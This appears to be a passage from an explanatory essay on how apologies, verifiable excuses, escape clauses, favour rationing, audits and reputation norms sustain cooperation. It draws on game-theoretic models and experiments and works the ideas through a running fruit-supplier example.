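After an accident, the defector can pay the victim instead of destroying the money. (After a deserved refusal this would defeat the purpose, since paying a cheat is much like helping one.) Suppose Ana's lorry breaks down in week 2 and she pays Ben 2 along with her apology. Their payoffs over weeks 2 and 3 compare as follows with the outcomes of plain forgiveness and contrition:

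| What follows the breakdown | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben forgives without compensation | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Ana accepts one retaliation | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ana pays Ben 2 and he forgives | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Compensation shares the loss as equally as contrition does, and it saves the crate that Ben would have withheld in retaliation.

The size of the payment matters because a partner could defect and apologise every week. If the payment is γ, this partner earns b − γ a week against someone who always forgives, while an honest partner earns b − c. The payment must therefore exceed c, the cost of helping. With b = 3 and c = 1, any payment above 1 deters the fake apologiser and so proves good faith, but Ben needs 3 to be as well off as if the fruit had arrived.

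Making apologies costly is not enough, because an opportunist can defect and refuse to pay. *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (Han, Pereira and colleagues) therefore combines apologies with an agreement made in advance. Before the first round, a player offers to commit to cooperation and pays a cost ε to arrange the agreement. Anyone who later defects by mistake apologises by paying the partner γ. A player who defects and doesn't apologise pays a penalty δ, and the relationship ends.

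Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 in which b was 2, c was 1, games lasted ten rounds on average and 5% of moves went wrong. An apology cost 2, arranging a commitment cost 1 and the penalty was 2.5. The population spent 75% of the time with everyone proposing commitments and apologising for mistakes. Without commitments, apologisers prevailed 23% of the time, while players who defected, accepted apologies and never offered any prevailed 48% of the time.

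Han and colleagues also derive when the apologising strategy has the advantage over each kind of opportunist. With the same settings, the apology must cost at least about 1.08 for the strategy to have the advantage over players who defect and apologise every round. This is slightly more than c because honest players also bear the cost of the agreement. The penalty must be at least about 2.15 for the strategy to have the advantage over players who never apologise. Without a penalty, b would have to be more than six times c, and at that ratio tit-for-tat could establish cooperation anyway.

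*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) models players who choose how to respond when a partner breaks an agreement. When apologies were impossible, the most successful players cooperated until the first breach and defected from then on, even though the breach might have been an accident. When apologies were possible and cost more than c but less than the penalty, players who apologised and forgave did best, and cooperation rose even when 10% of moves went wrong.

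Apologies that cost less than c were worse than no apologies, because players who defected and apologised every time took over and cooperation fell. Very costly apologies also failed, because players went back to taking revenge. When players could set their own terms, those who demanded a larger apology than they would offer always did badly.

### When people can spot a fake

In these models, players accept any apology that is costly enough. People can also judge whether someone means it, and Rosenstock and O'Connor's *When it's Good to Feel Bad* examines how far that ability can replace cost. To explain why guilt evolved, they suggest that it could have helped people make convincing apologies. Their players earn 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector earns 3 and the partner nothing. Guilt-prone players cooperate until a partner defects, apologise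 for their own accidents and forgive anyone whose apology they believe. Fakers always defect and then apologise, and each apology succeeds with probability p.

A guilt-prone player pays for an apology only after a rare accident and may then enjoy many rounds of cooperation, whereas a faker pays after every defection and gains only one more profitable defection each time. The faker must also convince the partner every time, since a partner who sees through one apology stops cooperating. The apology can therefore cost much less than the 1 that a faker gains by defecting.

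Rosenstock and O'Connor measured how often populations with random starting mixtures became entirely guilt-prone. Games averaged 20 rounds, and 1% of moves went wrong. When 95% of fake apologies succeeded, guilt evolved most often with an apology cost of 0.4, among the costs they tried. When 90% succeeded, the best cost was 0.2. When fakes were easier to spot than that, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve, because it harmed sincere players without doing much more to keep fakers out. Guilt evolved most often when apologies cost fakers more than sincere players, which might happen if victims demanded more from people who seemed insincere.

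The conclusion that apologies must cost more than helping depends on observers learning nothing from an apology except its cost. A reputation system that can detect most false apologies can let honest people apologize at a lower cost. But defection is always stable in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, so even apologies that cannot be faked will not establish cooperation in a population where everyone already defects.

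*Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012) presents a more general model, in which one party has imperfect information about two of the other's traits. It predicts that apologies will be more frequent in long relationships, early in relationships and between well-matched partners. The first prediction fits the arithmetic above, since a longer future gives a sincere person more to lose. Early in a relationship, a partner also has little other evidence to judge by. Ho's experiment with a trust game, in which one person risks money on another's honesty, found that communication mattered too.

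### How people respond to apologies

Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do sincere apologies need to be costly?*, tested a signalling model on people. *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation* explains that, in this model, an exploitative person might apologise just to get another chance to exploit the victim. Compensating the victim can cancel the profit from doing so, while someone who wants the relationship to continue can recover the cost over time. Merely saying sorry does not have this effect. Participants read short stories in which someone had wronged them, and costly apologies, such as cancelling an important appointment to apologise, seemed more sincere and led to more forgiveness.

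A victim can believe that someone is sorry and still not be ready to forgive. This may explain the association that Ohtsubo and Higuchi report in *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*. Using stories in which the harm was unintentional, ambiguous or malicious, they also tried to replicate an earlier finding and failed. That finding had suggested that a costly apology for unintentional harm seemed more sincere but did not lead to more forgiveness, perhaps because victims forgave accidents anyway.

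Apologies that require no sacrifice also work better than we would expect from the models. *Sorries seem to have the harder words* describes an experiment in which people performed badly because of a research assistant's mistakes. They felt better and were less aggressive towards the assistant if she apologised, even when she apologised privately and their poor evaluation stood. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, people whose partner had betrayed them were more likely to resume cooperation after an apology. In some of those apologies, the partner announced contrition in advance by offering to let the victim defect in return.

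*Explaining Cheap Signals and Trust Re-Extension* (Schniter and Sheremeta, 2014) reports that even anonymous strangers who are known to have broken someone's trust often regain it with promises and apologies that cost nothing. If so, people who judge defectors by their words will sometimes excuse opportunists. Trusting such apologies may still be reasonable where most apologisers are sincere or where people can recognise many of the insincere ones, but it gives opportunists a reason to learn to apologise well.

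The largest test was a field experiment with 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late, reported in *Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The effect of an apology depended on how the company made it, and some kinds could backfire. The most effective apology included a coupon for a future trip. This fits the signalling models, but a coupon also makes the next ride cheaper, so part of its effect may be unrelated to sincerity.

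Apologising was sometimes worse than sending nothing, particularly when the company apologised repeatedly. A likely reason is that customers take one apology to mean that a late ride was exceptional, but a second or third reminds them that rides are often late. Apologies may therefore help most after a first failure, when the customer has the least evidence about what to expect.

An apology can also be the wrong response to a justified refusal, because someone who rightly turns away a cheat has nothing to be sorry for and intends to do it again. The closest evidence concerns social rejection, where the person rejected need not have done anything wrong. In a study in *When Saying Sorry May Not Help*, people rated rejections with an apology as less sincere than those without one (mean ratings of 3.29 and 4.10). The apology did not reduce hurt feelings (5.20 with it and 5.21 without). People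 felt obliged to express forgiveness after an apology but did not feel significantly more forgiving.

For accidents and inability, the natural apology is "I'm sorry, it wasn't my fault." In an article on VoxEU, an economics website, Ho calls this perhaps the least effective kind, because it costs the least to say. Ho adds that it can work if the speaker can prove it in a way that is costly to fake. For example, a supplier whose lorry broke down could show a garage's repair bill, which would be such proof if forging one would cost more than an opportunist could gain from it.

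## Excuses that can be checked, priced or rationed

A garage's bill can prove one breakdown to one customer, but some misfortunes need no such proof because everybody can see them. When frost ruins a whole region's harvest, buyers know why no fruit came, and the only open question is whether the supplier had promised to deliver regardless of frost. Economists have studied this situation closely in lending to governments, because no higher authority can make a sovereign state pay, so its creditors rely largely on its concern for its reputation.

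### Defaults that lenders expected

Grossman and Van Huyck (1985), in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, started from three patterns in the history of government debt. Governments tend to default in bad times, they usually pay part of what they owe, and they can often borrow again soon afterwards. Grossman and Van Huyck explain the last pattern by arguing that lenders never expected full payment in bad times, and so don't treat every missed payment as a broken promise. They distinguish *excusable default*, in which a government pays less because of a misfortune that both sides had understood would reduce its payments, from *repudiation*, in which it pays less than that understanding requires.

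Suppose a country's income is 100 in a good year (80% probability), 60 in a bad year (15%) and 20 in a disastrous year (5%), so it averages 90. For simplicity, interest rates are zero. Each year the country borrows 70, keeps the money in safe assets, and at the end of the year repays the amount by which its income exceeds 20.

| Year | Income | Repayment | Left to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 80 | 90 |
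| Bad | 60 | 40 | 90 |
| Disastrous | 20 | 0 | 90 |

On average, the lenders get back the 70 they lent, because the extra 10 they earn in good years covers their losses in bad years. The loan works as insurance that pays out in advance, so the country doesn't have to collect money from thousands of small lenders after a disaster, or wait for them to verify the disaster before it cuts its payments.

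An excusable default gives lenders no reason to change their forecast of what the borrower will pay, because they expected 40 in a bad year and received 40. A country that pays 40 in a good year has departed from the schedule. In Grossman and Van Huyck's model, lenders then stop lending to it because they expect it to pay nothing in future.

The country is most tempted to repudiate in good years, when its largest payment is due. Suppose its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its spending, so that each extra unit matters less the more it already spends. If it repudiates in a good year, it can spend 170 that year instead of 90, but must then live on its fluctuating income. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile only if it values next year's satisfaction at least about 92.5% as much as this year's. Lenders would have to offer a less patient country less than 70, which would leave it with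 less protection against bad years.

The Iowa Code's rule deals with a different risk, although it looks like the opposite of this one. It excuses a seller when something happens that both sides had assumed would not happen. If both sides foresee a misfortune, they can include it in the price, as the lenders do here, and neither has a complaint when it occurs. Courts need a separate rule for misfortunes that nobody included in the price.

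Grossman and Van Huyck assume that everyone can verify how good or bad the year was. They also assume that a government never spends a loan it should have invested, though they acknowledge that the temptation is real. If one did, lenders who could see only the resulting poverty would excuse a misfortune that the borrower had brought on itself, much as a buyer might excuse a supplier who sold the fruit on Tuesday and had none left on Friday.

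### What a defaulter stands to lose

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that, under fairly general conditions, a reputation for repayment cannot support lending to small countries. Such lending has to rest on the direct sanctions available to creditors. Grossman and Han (1999), in *Sovereign debt and consumption smoothing*, trace this result to the model's assumption that a country that repudiates its debt can no longer borrow but can still buy ordinary insurance against bad years. It can therefore keep the money it owes and protect itself just as well as before. Lenders who foresee this will not lend without collateral.

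Grossman and Han show that the outcome depends both on the options left to a repudiator and on whether lenders accept lower payments in bad years:

| What a repudiator can still do | If lenders always require full payment | If payments fall in bad years |
|---|---|---|
| Save and buy insurance | No lending | No lending |
| Save | No lending | Some lending |
| Neither | Some lending | Some lending |

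They consider the top row unrealistic, because such insurance doesn't seem to exist and governments seem to borrow large amounts without collateral. The bottom row is also unrealistic, because a country can always save. That leaves the middle row, where lending depends entirely on excusable default.

Suppose a country must always pay its debts in full and gets through bad years by borrowing more. Once it reaches its debt limit, it can spend more than its income only after paying off some debt, just as a country that had repudiated its debt could do so only after saving. But the country that repudiated no longer has to pay its old debt, so repudiation is the better choice at any debt limit above zero, and lenders will not lend. If payments fall in bad years, however, a good reputation gives a country protection that savings cannot fully replace, since a long run of bad years can use up any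 savings.

In the middle row, a good reputation is valuable to borrowers only because it gets their next genuine excuse accepted, so they would have no reason to protect it if lenders accepted no excuses. The model is an extreme case. A fruit supplier's good reputation also brings in orders, so it would be worth something even if buyers never excused anyone.

### Paying to escape

Often only the defector knows how bad its circumstances are. A government that has promised to keep tariffs low may come under pressure from its own industries to raise them, and other governments can't tell how strong that pressure is. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, treat this pressure as private information that each government has when the time comes to carry out an agreement.

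Most trade agreements contain an *escape clause*, which lets a country suspend a concession without violating the agreement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, a country could do this if one of its industries was suffering serious injury. The country then had to negotiate compensation with the affected exporters or accept equivalent retaliation.

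*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models an escape clause in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the gain from defecting varies with political pressure. In each period a government can cooperate, use the clause at a cost k, or defect without paying, which ends cooperation for good. It cooperates when the gain from defecting is below k and uses the clause when the gain is higher. It abandons the agreement only if the gain is large and k exceeds the value of continued cooperation.

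After using the clause, a government returns to cooperation with its reputation intact. The international institution only verifies that the government paid, so nobody has to judge whether the pressure was real. Governments pay voluntarily because they want the agreement to continue.

Ana and Ben could use the same arrangement. Suppose a delivery is worth 3 to the recipient and usually costs the sender 1, but one week in ten it costs 5, and only the sender can tell which week that is. If both always deliver, each earns 1.6 a week on average. In a costly week, though, the sender must give up 5 to keep the exchange going, which is worthwhile only if the chance of another week is at least about 76%.

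Now suppose that either can skip a delivery by giving up 1.5, which they will do only in costly weeks. Each then earns an average of 1.65 a week, even if nobody receives the fee, and never has to give up more than 1.5 at a time. A 48% chance of another week is enough to sustain this arrangement. If the fee were below 1, both would skip every delivery. If it were above 5, neither would ever use it, and they would again have to give up 5 in a costly week or end the relationship.

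Rosendorff and Milner conclude that the fee must be neither too low nor too high, but this depends on governments having no cheaper way to defect. Governments can instead impose *antidumping duties* on goods that a foreign firm sells at less than fair value, and they owe no compensation because they are accusing the exporter of unfair trade.

American industries and officials started 92 cases under the US escape clause between 1975 and 1990. Thirteen industries received relief and seven more received adjustment assistance. Rosendorff and Milner report that countries had used antidumping rules more than 2,000 times worldwide since 1970. The two counts cover different places and periods, and some exporters do trade unfairly, so the gap doesn't measure abuse. But a government that yields to its own industries has an excuse at best, and it gives up less if it presents the tariff as a sanction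 against a wrongdoer. Some defectors will therefore choose the easier plea whether or not it fits.

### A limited stock of favours

Partners can limit how many more favours one of them receives than gives, instead of charging for each missed favour. *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, 2013) describes a scheme that Möbius studied in 2001 for partners who cannot see whether the other is able to help. Each starts with the same number of chips and hands one over for every favour received. Players help whenever they can, unless the partner has run out of chips, and they don't have to explain periods when they do no favours.

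Suppose that each week there is a 40% chance that only Ana can help, a 40% chance that only Ben can, and a 20% chance that neither can. As before, b = 3 and c = 1. The table shows how many chips they can use before one of them would do better by pretending to be unable to help:

| Chance of another week | Most chips each can start with | Share of possible favours done |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 1 | 67% |
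| 95% | 2 | 80% |
| 99% | 5 | 91% |

If Ana and Ben each start with N chips, there are 2N + 1 ways to divide the total between them, and in the long run each division is equally likely. A possible favour goes undone only when the would-be recipient has no chips, so the share of possible favours done is 2N/(2N + 1). With more chips, fewer favours would go undone, but someone who already holds many gains too little from another chip to make up for the 1 they lose by doing a favour. If Ana and Ben could each see when the other was able to help, they could do every possible favour as long as the chance of another week was at least 56%.

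A partner who never returns favours receives at most N of them before running out of chips. Someone who can't help for a whole season is cut off at the same point. Rationing therefore limits what a cheat can take, but it doesn't distinguish cheating from a long spell of inability.

Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell add a second uncertainty. In their game, a player who happens to receive money can send it to the other player. The money grows in value on average but is sometimes lost on the way. Only the recipient knows whether it arrived, so the sender can't tell whether a recipient who returns nothing had anything to return.

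In one model of favour trading, partners can do better if a favour owed shrinks whenever a period passes in which neither gives anything. Suppose Ana owes Ben a favour. If the debt stayed the same size, Ben could pretend to have nothing to send and wait for repayment. Because the debt shrinks each week that neither gives, he has a reason to keep giving while he waits. In Hopenhayn and Hauser, *Trading favors*, the best arrangement likewise lets the number of future favours owed for a current one vary with the history of favours received.

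Partners could also punish each other whenever neither of them gives. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell show that this can work very well if such periods are rare or if money seldom gets lost, but supports no cooperation if both problems are serious. The punishment also harms honest partners who both happened to have nothing that week.

Degan, Li and Xie (2024), in *Favor Exchange with Private Costs*, tested how people trade favours when only the giver knows the cost. In each round of a repeated game, two players decided whether to do each other a favour worth 10. The favour cost the giver either 1 or a high amount, which was 11 or 15 depending on the treatment. Each player had a 45% chance of the low cost, and the two never had it in the same round. Refusing at the high cost was efficient, but the other player couldn't tell whether a refusal was made at the high cost or the low one.

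Both players would do best, at 4.05 a round, if each helped exactly when the cost was low. This is not an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because nobody can detect a player who falsely acts as if the cost were high. Even so, average efficiency was 63%. Two strategies, never helping and helping exactly when the cost was low, together explained more than 61% of the data in every treatment. Some people apparently helped when the cost was low even though no one could have detected a false excuse.

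A further 10% to 30% of the data fitted a version of the chip scheme in which a player who has given the maximum number of unreturned favours may refuse until the partner returns one. This strategy became more common by around 10% when players could see the running balance. Degan and colleagues found no significant support for a stricter version, in which a player who has received the maximum must help next time whatever it costs. When the high cost was 11 and the limit was two favours, the stricter version would have earned 3.98 a round, compared with 3.48 for the lenient one. Degan and colleagues suggest that people find it more acceptable to reward someone who has given a lot than to demand a very costly favour from someone in debt.

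### Audits

Observers can sometimes discover a hidden circumstance by paying for an inspection. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) asked what contracts people would sign if inspection were their only way to learn each other's situation. In his model, only the owner of some resources knows how much there is unless someone pays to verify the amount.

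If a lender asks for more in good years than in bad ones but never inspects the books, the borrower will always report a bad year. The payment without an audit therefore has to be the same every year, and the lender can accept less only from borrowers who submit to an audit. This closely resembles ordinary debt, where a borrower who pays the agreed sum faces no questions and one who cannot pay must open the books. Townsend offers the cost of verification as one explanation for why people use such simple contracts instead of listing every contingency.

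In the earlier example, lenders who couldn't see the country's income would ask for 80 and audit only when the country offered less, which would happen in one year out of five. Buyers of fruit can similarly limit their investigations to missed deliveries that the supplier tries to excuse.

They may not even need to investigate all of those. The earlier threshold of one third, for b = 3 and c = 1, applies to excuses too, if audits are accurate and suppliers can't predict them. If a good name were worth 30 instead of 3, auditing slightly more than one excuse in thirty would be enough. Rare audits with severe consequences appear to be the cheapest policy, but harsher consequences also mean that an honest person loses more when an auditor makes a mistake.

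### When helping costs some people more

In the standing models described earlier, every donor pays the same cost c. Marietta Leina (2024), in *Three essays on indirect reciprocity*, lets the cost of helping differ from person to person. The rules of standing make no allowance for the difference. Let m be the share of players in good standing and w the chance of another round. In a steady state, helping is worthwhile only for those whose cost is at most

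wmb / (wm + 2 − 2w)

If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with b = 1 and w = 0.9, the share in good standing can settle at 78%. The other 22%, whose cost of helping is above 0.78, refuse and lose their standing, even though their help would benefit the recipient more than it cost them. There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody helps, because good standing is worth nothing if nobody has it.

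If more people have high costs than low ones, the outcome can depend on where the population starts. In one of Marietta Leina's examples, the share in good standing can stay at 50%, at about 9% or at zero. If people gradually adopt whatever leaves them better off, the share moves to 50% when it starts above about 9%, and cooperation disappears when it starts below that.

The thesis also considers players who cannot help at all. If everyone knows who they are, they can keep what Marietta Leina calls "honorary" good standing, and others go on helping them. If nobody can tell inability from unwillingness, they fall into bad standing and receive nothing. Let ε be the share of players who cannot help. Cooperation requires

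w > 2c / [(1 − ε)b + c]

when inability is public, and

w > 2c / [(1 − ε)(b − c) + 2c]

when it is private. With b = 3, c = 1 and one player in five unable to help, w must exceed 59% in the public case and 56% in the private case. If everyone could help, 50% would be enough.

These formulas make the private case slightly easier to satisfy, although Marietta Leina describes it as the stricter one. It is easier because able players no longer help people who can never help in return. A community that excuses the unable therefore needs a somewhat longer future to sustain cooperation, though the difference is only three percentage points with these numbers.

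One of the thesis's laboratory experiments compared image scoring with a version of standing among people with different costs of helping. Image scoring led to more help overall, but standing made help more reciprocal because people with low costs formed cooperative "clubs". People with high costs may find it hard to join such a club even if they are willing to do their share.

### How accurate do checks have to be?

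A simple illustrative calculation shows how fees and checks work together. Assume an unexplained defection already loses more than it gains, so a cheat who defects will always invent an excuse. Each claim carries a fee f. Observers reject a share α of honest claims and a share δ of false ones, and a rejected claimant loses L. Defecting is worth v to someone with a genuine reason and g to a cheat.

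People with genuine reasons will use them if

f + αL < v

and false claims don't pay if

f + δL > g

Without a fee, the penalty L must therefore lie between g/δ and v/α, which is possible only if δ/α is greater than g/v. For example, if a cheat gains twice as much from defecting as an honest claimant does, observers must reject false claims more than twice as often as honest ones.

The table uses g = 10, v = 5 and δ = 0.4:

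| Honest claims rejected (α) | Fee (f) | L must be above | L must be below | Can any penalty work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 25 | 100 | Yes |
| 5% | 2 | 20 | 60 | Yes |
| 30% | 0 | 25 | 16.7 | No |
| 30% | 2 | 20 | 10 | No |

The observers in the top row miss 60% of false claims, and the system still works because they seldom reject honest ones. Those in the third row catch just as many cheats, but any penalty large enough to deter cheating also stops honest people from making claims.

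Adding a fee doesn't fix the problem in the third row, because it takes the same amount from both kinds of claimant and honest ones had less to gain in the first place. With a fee of 2, an honest claimant can gain at most 3 and a cheat can gain 8, so observers would have to reject false claims more than 2.67 times as often as honest ones, compared with twice as often without the fee.

A fee can still help when penalties are limited. Nobody can lose more reputation than they have, so a penalty of 25 is impossible if a good name is worth only 22. With a fee of 2, a penalty of 21 is enough. A false claimant then loses 10.4 on average, the same as with no fee and a penalty of 26, but an honest claimant's average loss rises from 1.30 to 3.05.

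Without any checks, a fee works only if it is higher than g, to deter cheats, and lower than v, so that honest people will still pay it. This requires v to be greater than g. Escape clauses depend on this condition, which holds because a government under severe pressure gains more from raising tariffs than one under ordinary pressure. It also holds for Ana and Ben when skipping a delivery saves 5 in a costly week and 1 in any other.

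The condition often fails when someone defects for another person's sake. Suppose Ana's driver stops to pull a stranger out of a wrecked car, and the fruit spoils. Stopping is right, but Ana gains nothing from it, whereas a supplier who invents the same story can sell the crates to a higher bidder. A fee high enough to deter that supplier would discourage Ana from letting her drivers stop. Buyers who want drivers to stop in such cases have to check the story, for instance by asking the police whether there was a crash on that road.

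## How people judge defection

Buyers who have confirmed a supplier's story still have to judge the supplier. Models of indirect reciprocity assume a norm for making that judgment. Experimenters have tried to find out which norm people use, and most have started with the refusal to help a cheat, because it lowers a person's reputation under image scoring but not under standing.

### Refusing a cheat when money is at stake

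*Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001) tested image scoring and standing in 23 groups of seven people. One member of each group had secret instructions to refuse every request for help. Under both norms, the others should refuse to help this player, but only image scoring lowers their own reputation for refusing. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) reports that people who had to deal with this player lost almost as much help as image scoring predicts, and much more than standing predicts. They also refused other players less often, as if they expected to have lost reputation and wanted to win it back.

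Twelve of the groups received second-order information and eleven did not, with no obvious difference in behaviour. Milinski thinks this is probably because all the players had watched every earlier interaction anyway, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether people use such information. He suggests that people prefer image scoring because it still works when some information is missing. To judge a refusal by standing, an observer must know whether the recipient's own last refusal was justified, which may depend on the refusal before that. An image score is a running total of help and refusals, so missing a few interactions changes it little.

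*Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2005) describes an experiment in which 192 students played 14 rounds of a helping game and never met the same person twice. Helping gave the recipient $1.25 and cost the donor either $0.25 or $0.75. On screen, some donors saw nothing about the recipient's history, some saw what the recipient had last done, and some also saw how the recipient's previous partner had last behaved. *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019) describes a similar game with 168 people.

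The table shows how often donors with second-order information helped a recipient, depending on what the recipient had last done. A "helper" is someone who helped in their previous decision, and a "refuser" is someone who refused.

| Experiment | c/b | Had helped a helper | Had helped a refuser | Had refused a refuser | Had refused a helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolton and colleagues | 1/5 | 91% | 80% | 75% | 50% |
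| Bolton and colleagues | 3/5 | 66% | 49% | 32% | 29% |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1/5 | 86% | 85% | 49% | 47% |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 2/5 | 82% | 69% | 40% | 47% |

There was only one treatment in which people who had refused a refuser received noticeably more help than people who had refused a helper, and the difference was not statistically significant. Gaudeul and colleagues counted only seven decisions in that treatment about someone who had refused a refuser and ten about someone who had refused a helper.

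In Bolton and colleagues' experiment, second-order information raised cooperation whether helping was cheap or expensive, mainly by increasing the reward for helping. Recipients who had last helped someone received help 60% of the time when donors knew only that, and 80% when donors also knew whom they had helped. Recipients who had last refused received help 39% of the time without the extra information and 35% with it.

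Donors can have a selfish reason to refuse people who have refused others, even if nobody gives them credit for it. A donor gains from helping only if it raises their own chance of receiving help next time by more than c/b, the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the recipient. In Bolton and colleagues' low-cost treatment, where c/b is 20%, helping a helper raised that chance by 41 percentage points and helping a refuser raised it by only five. A self-interested donor should therefore have helped only helpers, although the second figure rests on very few cases. In Gaudeul and colleagues' low-cost treatment, the gains were 39 and 36 points, so a self-interested donor should have helped everyone, which is the weakness that Leimar and Hammerstein saw in image scoring. In the two high-cost treatments, donors did not gain from helping either kind of recipient.

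Gaudeul and colleagues also asked everyone, in rounds 5 and 11, what they would do for each of the four histories. In round 11, 48 of the 168 participants would help everyone, 46 would refuse anyone who had refused, and 18 would help nobody. Only 16 chose the standing strategy of refusing only those who had refused a helper. Another 19 did the opposite, refusing only those who had refused a refuser, so the two groups largely cancel out in the averages. Of the 16 people who had chosen the standing strategy in round 5, 12 chose it again in round 11, and nine of the 15 who had chosen its opposite also repeated their choice, so these choices were not simply mistakes.

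### Looking up the reason for a refusal

Two experiments let donors decide whether to look into a recipient's past. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) summarises the first, by Ule and colleagues (2009). Its 140 participants played 100 rounds in which donors could help, do nothing or pay to punish. Donors saw the recipient's recent actions and could pay a small sum for second-order information. When punishment was only symbolic, 50% of participants followed an image-scoring strategy and 25% a standing strategy. When punishment cost its target money, the shares were 39.5% and 17.1%.

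In the second experiment of *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016), 160 people played 100 rounds in groups of ten. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions and, in 12 of the 16 groups, could look up the circumstances of one of those decisions. Looking was free in six of these groups and cost 5 points in the other six, where helping cost 200 points and gave the recipient 250.

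Donors looked at information about a recipient's past decisions in roughly a third of the cases where they could. Refusals accounted for 62.5% of requests when information was free and 87.5% when it cost something. Donors looked most often when a recipient's record was mixed. After looking, they usually helped someone who had refused a defector and usually turned away someone who had refused a cooperative player.

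That result describes the people who chose to look. When Swakman and colleagues classified individual strategies, the most common was to consider only whether the recipient had helped. According to Tateishi and Imada, about 40% of participants did this, while about 30% used second-order information when it was free and 10% when they had to pay. Many people will therefore probably not read the reasons for a refusal if a reputation system merely makes them available.

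### Neither good nor bad

Donors in these games may refuse to help someone they think well of because helping lowers their own payoff, so ratings are a more direct measure of how people judge each other. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports three experiments with 200 people each, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing service. In the first, a restaurant worker, Alice, asks her colleague Bob to take over her night shift, and he agrees or refuses. Alice either works hard and always covers for others or often takes nights off for selfish reasons. In the second, Alice asks a neighbour for personal advice. The third describes a donation game in which the recipient has given in all of the last five rounds or in none.

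Participants said how reliable the donor was, how much they liked the donor and how sympathetic they felt. The combined score runs from 3 to 15, with 9 in the middle. The medians were:

| What the donor did | Night shift | Advice | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |

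Most participants rated refusing a bad recipient close to neutral. The middle half of the scores ran from 9 to 11 for the night shift, 9 to 10 for the advice and 8 to 10 for the game, so the median of 9 did not come from an even split between approval and disapproval. Yamamoto and colleagues could not tell whether the people who gave near-neutral ratings were withholding judgment or did not know what to think.

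All the donors in that study started without a reputation, so it couldn't show whether a refusal leaves a reputation where it was or moves it to neutral. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, settled this with 18 scenarios. Donor and recipient each had a good reputation, a bad one or none, which participants treated as neutral, and the donor either helped or refused. Each participant rated one scenario. Sorting the ratings into three levels gives the following pattern:

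| Donor's reputation before | After helping anyone | After refusing a bad recipient | After refusing a neutral or good recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Neutral |
| Neutral | Good | Neutral | Bad |
| Bad | Neutral | Bad | Bad |

Helping raises the donor's reputation by one level, unless it is already good. Refusing to help lowers it by one level, unless it is already bad, but refusing a recipient with a bad reputation leaves it unchanged.

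Tateishi and Imada obtained broadly similar ratings from 604 people in Japan, who scored donors in a donation game from 0 to 100. Refusing a good recipient earned about 16 points less than refusing a bad one, and helping a good recipient earned about four points more than helping a bad one. Tateishi and Imada also divided participants into two groups by their taste in paintings, and expected them to pay more attention to the recipient's record when donor and recipient both belonged to their own group. Participants did so when the donor helped, but not when the donor refused.

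Tateishi and Imada also asked whether participants would donate to each donor, and the result was reversed. People were more willing to donate to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one. The researchers have no clear explanation, but suggest that participants may have disliked recipients who gave every time. The same pattern would appear if some participants had mistakenly answered about the recipient instead of the donor, since participants were more willing to donate when the recipient was good, whatever the donor had done. The question was hypothetical, so the answers are weaker evidence than decisions about real money, but they suggest that people may not act on the reputations they assign.

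### Why the results differ

Some of these findings can be reconciled if people rate refusing to help a defector as neutral, which is worse than helping but better than refusing a cooperative player. Milinski and colleagues found that people who had refused a defector were penalized, whereas standing predicts that they would lose no help. Swakman and colleagues found that such people were rewarded compared with those who had refused a cooperative player.

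Milinski and colleagues' players also had to follow a whole group for 16 rounds while making their own decisions, whereas Tateishi and Imada's participants read short descriptions and answered comprehension questions. Tateishi and Imada suspect that mental effort partly explains the different results, though nobody has tested this directly.

How people rate someone's reputation depends on the word used for a good reputation. In a 2008 study by Mashima and Takahashi (also summarised by Tateishi and Imada), 282 people rated someone who helped a bad recipient as more generous, but as behaving less appropriately, than someone who helped a good one.

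Participants also had to work out for themselves what a refusal meant, whereas real communities can agree on this in advance. Bolton and colleagues cite the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century merchants who relied on agents in other Mediterranean ports. According to the historian Avner Greif, the merchants agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated one of them. If such an agent later traded as a merchant, other agents could cheat him without being considered cheats. Such an explicit rule may produce more agreement than laboratory participants reached on their own.

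### What this means for the models

Yamamoto and colleagues concluded in 2020 that people depart from the theory, which requires observers to approve of refusing to help a cheat. The 2025 results narrow that gap, because participants rated good donors who refused to help bad recipients as good, and the leading eight norms require only that such donors stay good.

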